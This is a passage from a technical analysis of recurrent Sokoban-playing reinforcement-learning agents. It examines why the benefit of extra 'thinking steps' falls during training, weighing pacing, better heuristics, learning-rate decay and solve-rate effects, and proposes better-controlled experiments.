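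The constant total is harder to explain. By the calculation above, halving what the agent loses by waiting should lower the improvement that justifies a four-step delay from 12–16 points to about 5–9. An agent that weighed this loss against the benefit should have waited more often. Perhaps few levels fall between the two thresholds. Or perhaps the agent delays whenever its plan is not yet settled, however much it loses by waiting, and training only determines which harmless action it takes in the meantime. In that case, the amount of extra computation is not finely tuned to the loss.

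Lowering the penalty for the action did not make the agents stronger. The retrained networks solved 60% to 70% of the levels. If these were medium levels, as seems likely from the figures, none clearly outperformed the main network, which solved 66.6% after 500 million steps and 70.4% after a billion.

The experiment compares networks trained under different penalties, so it provides little evidence about when pacing develops during training. In principle, a researcher could adapt it to study this by recording how often each checkpoint chooses the do-nothing action before its first push, since that action is much easier to count than a cycle.

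### No count of pacing over training

In the ICLR slides, Taufeeque and colleagues state that the agent learned during training to pace in order to get more time. The finished network's pacing must have come from its training, but the group's pacing results for its main network all concern the finished version. Neither the group's 2025 paper nor the slides include a count of cycles at earlier checkpoints, so it is unknown whether pacing became more common after 200 million steps, when the gain on medium levels began to fall.

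To measure useful pacing over training, a researcher would have to count, at each checkpoint, only the cycles that disappear when the agent gets the same number of thinking steps. An untrained network moves more or less at random and keeps returning to earlier states, so the total number of cycles is probably highest at the beginning and falls as the agent learns to play. Useful pacing might grow while the total falls.

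The average reward provides some indirect evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues report it alongside the solve rate on 1,000 unfiltered levels at four points in training. Because a solved level earns 14 points minus 0.1 per move, one can use the average reward to estimate how many moves the agent needed. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a failed attempt lasts the full 120 steps and ends with two or three boxes on targets, for an average of −9.5 points.

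| Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Average reward | Moves per solved level (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 9.58 | 35.0 |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 10.21 | 33.7 |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 10.47 | 33.7 |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 10.52 | 33.4 |

Valuing a failed attempt at half a point more or less changes the estimates by only about 0.2 moves. The agent became slightly faster between 100 and 500 million steps, and its speed hardly changed after that. Nearly all of the later increase in reward came from solving more levels. If pacing had become much more common on these levels after 500 million steps, solutions should have become longer, unless the agent saved as many moves elsewhere.

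This is weak evidence against a large rise in pacing, because the unfiltered levels are mostly easy and the agent has little reason to pace on them. The medium levels would be more informative, but the same calculation is too imprecise there. At 100 million steps the agent failed more than half of them, and changing the assumed reward for a failed attempt from −10 to −9 raises the estimate from about 52 moves to 63. The effect of pacing would be much smaller than that. With one cycle for every 3.6 levels, it would add about one move per level if each cycle took four moves.

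Researchers outside FAR.AI may be able to make the missing measurement, because intermediate copies of at least one DRC(3,3) network seem to be public. FAR.AI published its trained networks on a page called *Trained learned planners*, where each copy's folder is labelled with the training step at which the group saved it. The page lists the final copy of the network that the papers analyse. For a different DRC(3,3) run, the change history of the repository, *learned-planner* (2024), includes a July 2024 entry titled "Upload all the checkpoints".

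### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations imply different behavior from the agent as the gain on medium levels falls. The most useful levels for comparing them are those that the network at 200 million steps solved only after thinking steps and the finished network solves without them.

| Observation | If better heuristics caused the decline | If pacing caused the decline |
|---|---|---|
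| Cycles on medium levels that thinking steps can replace | Stay as common or become rarer after 200 million steps | Become more common after 200 million steps |
| How the finished agent solves levels that once needed thinking steps | It goes straight to the first box | It moves in a cycle first |
| Plan in memory when the agent makes its first move | Becomes more accurate during training | Can stay as poor as before |
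| Gain in a run with a higher penalty per step | Still fades on medium levels | Fades less, because pacing is more expensive |

Both could be true, since a network could learn better rules for common situations and pace in the rest. Sorting the levels in the second row by whether the finished agent starts with a cycle would give a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

The results on hard levels fit the heuristics explanation somewhat better than the pacing one. If the agent's heuristics improve mainly on the kinds of levels it meets in training, they should help on medium levels sooner than on hard ones, and extra thinking should remain useful where they fail. Pacing should help on hard levels too, so if the agent had learned to pace there, the gain should have fallen there as well.

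Pacing could still explain the split. The agent might need more time on hard levels than a short cycle provides, so it would benefit from both pacing and free thinking steps. It might also not recognise that waiting would help on hard levels, since it rarely sees them in training. Counting cycles on hard levels and checking whether they come before successes or failures would test both possibilities.

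There is thus strong evidence that the finished agent paces, but only circumstantial evidence that pacing contributes to the decline in the gain. The evidence for better heuristics is weaker still in one respect, because the researchers did not isolate any heuristic and show that it replaced thinking. But better heuristics are a reasonable explanation of the curves, and both the hard levels and the steady number of moves on unfiltered levels favour this explanation over pacing.

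### The falling learning rate

FAR.AI lowered the learning rate steadily throughout the run, so the size of the weight updates changed along with the network's experience. This also complicates any explanation based on what the network learned at a given stage. The table shows the learning rate at several points, calculated from the schedule.

| Training steps | Learning rate | Share of the starting value |
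|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.000386 | 97% |
| 200 million | 0.000360 | 90% |
| 500 million | 0.000301 | 75% |
| 1 billion | 0.000202 | 51% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.000103 | 26% |
| 2 billion | 0.000004 | 1% |

The early rise happened while the learning rate was almost constant, so the learning rate schedule is unlikely to have caused it. But the slow decline on medium levels coincides with nearly all of the learning rate's decrease, and a smaller learning rate alone could reduce the gain. With large updates, the weights keep moving around a good solution, and the network may misjudge a first move that it judged correctly at the previous checkpoint. Extra ticks could correct some of these errors. As the updates shrink, the weights settle and the errors become rarer, which leaves fewer for the extra ticks to correct.

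This account would also have to explain the hard levels. Smaller updates should make the network more reliable there too, and it might then come close enough to a solution for extra ticks to let it finish. Smaller updates could therefore raise the gain on hard levels while lowering it on medium levels.

The learning rate and the amount of experience both changed steadily with the number of training steps, so analyzing this run alone cannot separate their effects. The Cambridge run does not help, because its checkpoints stop at 50 million steps, when its learning rate was still 80% of the starting value. If the decline depends on the learning rate schedule, it should begin sooner in a run planned to be shorter, whereas if it depends on experience, it should begin after about the same number of environment steps whatever the planned length.

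## Does the gain follow the agent's overall skill?

The gain from extra thinking steps rises with the agent's skill only early in training. On medium levels, FAR.AI's network kept improving until the end of its run, but its gain shrank after about 200 million environment steps. This decline does not show that the network became worse at using extra time, because a better network fails fewer levels and so has fewer left to solve by thinking longer.

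### Skill and gain over the run

Taufeeque and colleagues list the DRC(3,3)'s solve rates without thinking steps at four points in training. In the table, the share of medium levels failed is calculated by subtraction, and the last column gives the gain from eight thinking steps as they describe it.

| Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved | Medium levels failed (calculated) | Thinking gain on medium levels |
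|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 52.1% | Strong, still growing a little |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 33.4% | Past its peak, falling slowly |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 29.6% | Falling slowly |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 23.4% | At most 4.7 points |

For most of the run, the solve rate on medium levels is a better measure of the agent's skill than the solve rate on unfiltered levels, which nearly stops rising long before the agent stops improving. Over the last billion steps, the solve rate rose by 6.2 points on medium levels but by only 0.1 points (one level in a test set of 1,000) on unfiltered levels.

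Skill on medium levels also depends on which levels the agent trained on. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and it solved 91.5% of them after a billion steps. FAR.AI's network, which trained on unfiltered levels, solved 70.4% of medium levels after the same number of steps.

Only FAR.AI's run shows skill and gain moving in opposite directions, because the Cambridge group's checkpoints stop while both are still rising.

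### Fewer failures left to rescue

Waiting can only turn a failure into a success if there is a failure to begin with. One way to allow for this is to divide the thinking gain by the percentage of levels that the agent fails without thinking steps:

recovered share = gain / (100% − solve rate without thinking steps)

The finished network failed 23.4% of the medium levels and gained 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps, so the extra steps recovered about 20% of its failures (4.7 / 23.4). To recover the same share earlier, it would have needed a gain of about 10.5 points at 100 million training steps, 6.7 at 500 million and 5.9 at 1 billion (calculated).

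The gain can therefore fall while the recovered share stays constant or even rises. If the gain at 100 million steps had been 8 points, it would have fallen by more than 40% by the end of the run, while the recovered share would have risen from 15% to 20%. The recovered share fell on medium levels only if the gain at 100 million steps was more than 2.2 times the final gain.

The published curves don't settle whether it was. Taufeeque and colleagues plot the gain without listing its values, and they describe the decline on medium levels only as slow. The arithmetic is also slightly mismatched, because the 4.7 points come from six thinking steps and the training curve uses eight. Six steps gave the best result for the finished network, so its gain from eight is the same or slightly lower. If the gain from eight were 4.5 points, for example, the gains needed for a constant share would be 10.0,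 6.4 and 5.7 points.

The direction is clearer on hard levels, where the gain held steady or grew after 200 million steps. The network very likely also failed fewer hard levels as training went on, given its progress on the medium ones. If so, its recovered share must have risen.

### Other ways to hold the benefit constant

A weakness of the recovered share is that it combines levels gained and levels lost. Six thinking steps let the finished network solve 29% of the medium levels it otherwise failed, or 6.87% of all medium levels. They also made it fail 2.9% of the medium levels it otherwise solved, or 2.23% of all medium levels. As an agent improves, it has fewer failures to recover and more successes to lose, so its recovered share would fall even if the 29% and 2.9% rates stayed the same.

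A constant recovered share of 20% would also mean that an untrained network, which fails nearly every level, could solve a fifth of those levels by waiting. That is absurd, so the share must have started near zero and risen during training.

Odds avoid this problem. The finished network solves 76.6 levels for every 23.4 that it fails, which gives odds of 3.27 to 1. After six thinking steps, the odds are 4.35 to 1, so waiting multiplies them by about 1.33. If p is the solve rate without thinking steps and R is this multiplier, the solve rate after waiting is

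R p / (R p + 1 − p)

The next table shows what the gain on medium levels would have been at each stage if one of these measures had stayed at its final value throughout. All the figures were calculated for this reference.

| Training steps | Same recovered share (20%) | Same rates of rescue and loss (29% and 2.9%) | Same multiplier of the odds (1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10.5 points | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
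| 500 million | 6.7 points | 7.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 1 billion | 5.9 points | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 2 billion | 4.7 points | 4.6 points | 4.7 points |

The gain falls in every column, so it should decline on medium levels even if the network's use of extra time hasn't changed. But the size of the expected decline varies widely between columns. A measured gain of 9 points at 100 million steps would be a rising benefit judged by the recovered share but a falling one judged by the odds.

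A constant odds multiplier could also explain the split between medium and hard levels. With a multiplier of 1.33, the gain is close to zero for a network that solves almost nothing, peaks at 7.1 points when the network solves about 46% of the levels, and then shrinks. FAR.AI's network passed that point on medium levels at around 100 million steps but never reached it on hard levels, where it solved only 42.8% at the end of the run. The gain should therefore fall on medium levels for most of the run, while on hard levels it should grow more slowly over time and then flatten out. FAR.AI describes roughly this pattern, and the constant multiplier would explain it without better heuristics or pacing.

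The gain on medium levels grew until about 200 million steps, somewhat later than this calculation suggests. But the gain stays within half a point of its maximum while the solve rate rises from about 35% to 60%, so a small error in the measured gain could easily move the apparent peak.

FAR.AI's existing data could test whether the gain depends only on the solve rate. If so, the finished network should gain as much on hard levels as it did on medium levels shortly before 100 million training steps, when it solved about 43% of the medium levels. A much larger gain on hard levels would show that the type of level or the amount of training matters too.

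None of these measures accounts for changes in which levels the network fails. At 100 million steps, it failed more than half of the medium levels, including many that it soon learned to solve. The levels it still failed at the end were probably harder on average, so recovering 20% of them may take more ability than recovering 20% of the earlier failures. A fairer comparison would follow a fixed group of levels, such as those that every checkpoint from 100 million steps onwards fails without thinking steps, and record how many each checkpoint solves with them.

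### Skill without any gain

A network can become good at Sokoban without ever benefiting from extra thinking steps. FAR.AI's ResNet, which has no memory, solved 59.4% of the medium levels after 2 billion training steps. The DRC(3,3) solved fewer at 100 million training steps, when it already gained a lot from extra thinking steps.

The ResNet also seems to form plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all its layers to predict the direction of future box pushes, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5%. The probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. When they probed each layer separately, the plan improved through the first four of the network's nine blocks. The ResNet thus builds its plan within a single pass and rebuilds it from the picture at every move. Its plan did not improve over the steps of an episode, whereas the DRC's did.

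The small DRC(1,1) performed worse than the ResNet on medium levels, but its thinking gain was similar to that of the much stronger DRC(3,3). Across the three networks, the gain doesn't follow the solve rate. The gain requires a memory that lasts between moves, and skill can affect its size only in a network that has one.

### Equal on easy levels, about equal on harder ones

By the end of training, the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels and the ResNet solved 59.4%. Recurrence may give a special advantage on difficult levels, where an agent has to look further ahead. If so, when a DRC and a ResNet solve the same share of easy levels, the DRC should solve more of the harder ones.

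Taufeeque and colleagues plotted many checkpoints' solve rates on unfiltered levels against their solve rates on medium and hard levels. DRC(3,3) and ResNet checkpoints that did about equally well on the easier, unfiltered levels also did about equally well on the harder ones. This suggests that recurrence mainly makes the network learn faster.

The DRC(3,3) learned much faster than the ResNet. It reached 95.4% on unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, while the ResNet took 1 billion. It reached 97.9% after 500 million steps, while the ResNet took 2 billion. In the 2019 experiments by Guez and colleagues, the DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered levels after 20 million steps, and their ResNet solved 14% at that point.

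These two exact matches in FAR.AI's solve rates allow a closer look.

| Unfiltered levels solved by both | Medium levels solved by the ResNet | Medium levels solved by the DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 50.0% (at 1 billion steps) | 47.9% (at 100 million steps) |
| 97.9% | 59.4% (at 2 billion steps) | 66.6% (at 500 million steps) |

When the two networks are matched at a 95.4% solve rate on unfiltered levels, the ResNet is slightly ahead on medium levels. At 97.9%, the DRC leads by 7.2 points, so it is hard to call them equal. However, the match is imprecise because the unfiltered test set has only 1,000 levels, which gives a solve rate of 97.9% a standard error of about 0.45 points. In this range, each additional point on unfiltered levels goes with about 4 more points on medium levels for the ResNet and 7.5 for the DRC. Matching errors could therefore easily produce a gap of two to five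 points on medium levels (calculated).

The lead at 97.9% is suggestive but could be partly due to chance. If it is real, recurrence may start to matter more as the agents approach their limit on easy levels. A test on 50,000 unfiltered levels would reduce the standard error to 0.06 points and remove most of the doubt.

Networks with equal solve rates can play differently. At a 95.4% solve rate, the ResNet's average reward on unfiltered levels was 9.75, against 9.58 for the DRC. At 97.9%, it was 10.29 against 10.21. If shorter play explains all of this difference, the ResNet used 1.7 fewer moves per level at the lower solve rate and 0.8 fewer at the higher one (calculated). The DRC may need the extra moves for pacing, which the ResNet cannot do.

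All these comparisons use agents that act immediately, so they leave out the benefit of extra thinking steps, which only the DRC can use. Adding the DRC's results after waiting to the same plot would show whether extra thinking works like additional training. If it does, waiting would move a checkpoint along the common curve, with easy and hard levels improving in the usual proportion. If waiting moved the checkpoint above the curve, extra thinking would help specifically on harder levels.

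Taufeeque and colleagues note that the DRC(1,1) is a slight exception to the common curve, because it did consistently worse on harder levels than networks that matched it on easy ones. It is recurrent, so memory alone doesn't help on hard levels. But it does less computation per move than the DRC(3,3) or the ResNet. It runs only one recurrent layer per move, while the DRC(3,3) runs nine and the ResNet's nine blocks contain 27 convolutional layers.

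### How the choice of levels affects the comparison

Guez and colleagues chose the levels in the medium and hard sets because DRC networks had failed on them, so the sets are not neutral tests of these networks. Networks with the same design may tend to fail on the same levels. If so, the selection puts a DRC at a disadvantage compared with a ResNet, which may have different weaknesses.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet each fail 200 levels in a pool of 1,000, and the hard set consists of the 200 levels that an earlier DRC(3,3) failed. The new DRC fails 140 of those 200 levels, but the ResNet, which tends to fail different levels, fails only 100. The DRC then solves 30% of the hard set and the ResNet 50%, although both solve 80% of the whole pool.

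A DRC(3,3), the same design as FAR.AI's and the Cambridge group's agents, selected the hard levels that both groups used. The similar results of the DRC and the ResNet on those levels could therefore hide a real advantage for the DRC. A DRC(1,1) with its memory wiped at every move selected the medium levels, so they probably include many that one layer of computation cannot handle. This bias should hurt the ordinary DRC(1,1) most and may explain part of that network's weakness on harder levels.

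Selection cannot be the whole explanation for the DRC(1,1), though. Guez and colleagues also trained networks on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with up to seven, and they did not choose the test levels based on any network's failures. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and the DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

The selection also makes a benefit from waiting more likely to appear, so the 4.7-point gain on the medium set may overstate the benefit for Sokoban levels of similar length that were not selected this way.

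### A cleaner test

A better test would compare the gain between networks of equal skill, with many separately trained networks and levels chosen without using any network.

Researchers could generate new levels with the original random generator and group them by the length of the shortest solution. The levels in each group would then have similar solution lengths, and no network's weaknesses would influence the selection. FAR.AI has already published A* solutions for Boxoban levels and reports that A* takes at most about 15 minutes per level on one processor. Solving 10,000 new levels would therefore take at most about 2,500 processor hours (calculated).

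Solution length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a short level can contain a trap and a long one can be straightforward. To control for this, Bush and colleagues designed eight levels and made a version of each with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, so that only the distance changed. Their fully trained agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without any thinking steps, but needed three steps to solve at least half of those with the longest. A larger test could use random levels to measure typical play and matched sets like these to measure how far ahead the agent looks.

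The number of networks matters at least as much as the number of levels. If the gain varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point difference between two types of network with 80% probability would take about 35 runs of each type, and a two-point difference would take about 9. The standard deviation is a guess, since the published gains for each type of network come from a single run. With five runs of each type, the number that FAR.AI trained, only differences of about 2.7 points or more would be detectable (calculated).

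Within a single run, skill and training time increase together, so researchers cannot tell which of them affects the gain. With many runs, they can compare a fast learner and a slow learner at the points where each solves, for example, 60% of the levels. The large differences between FAR.AI's five runs would be useful here because they provide networks with the same skill after different amounts of training. Researchers could create more such differences by varying the learning rate or the number of training levels. Guez and colleagues, for example, trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels.

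Matching networks by skill could mislead if researchers measure skill and gain on the same test levels. If the sample happens to contain many levels that a network fails, its skill looks too low. Its gain also looks too high, because there are more failures that extra thinking could fix. For FAR.AI's finished network, the errors in the two measurements have a correlation of about −0.46 (calculated from the shares of levels gained and lost). With 1,000 levels per checkpoint, this would make weaker networks appear to gain more. Measuring skill on one half of the levels and gain on the other half avoids the problem.

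The same levels could settle the comparison with the ResNet, because their selection would not depend on either architecture. If DRC networks with the same solve rate have the same gain regardless of how long they trained, skill alone explains the decline on medium levels. If the networks that trained longer gain less, they must have learned something during the additional training that replaces extra thinking, such as better heuristics or pacing. If networks with the same skill and training time still differ widely in their gain, the ability to use extra time develops partly by chance, and a curve from one run is weak evidence about DRC agents in general.
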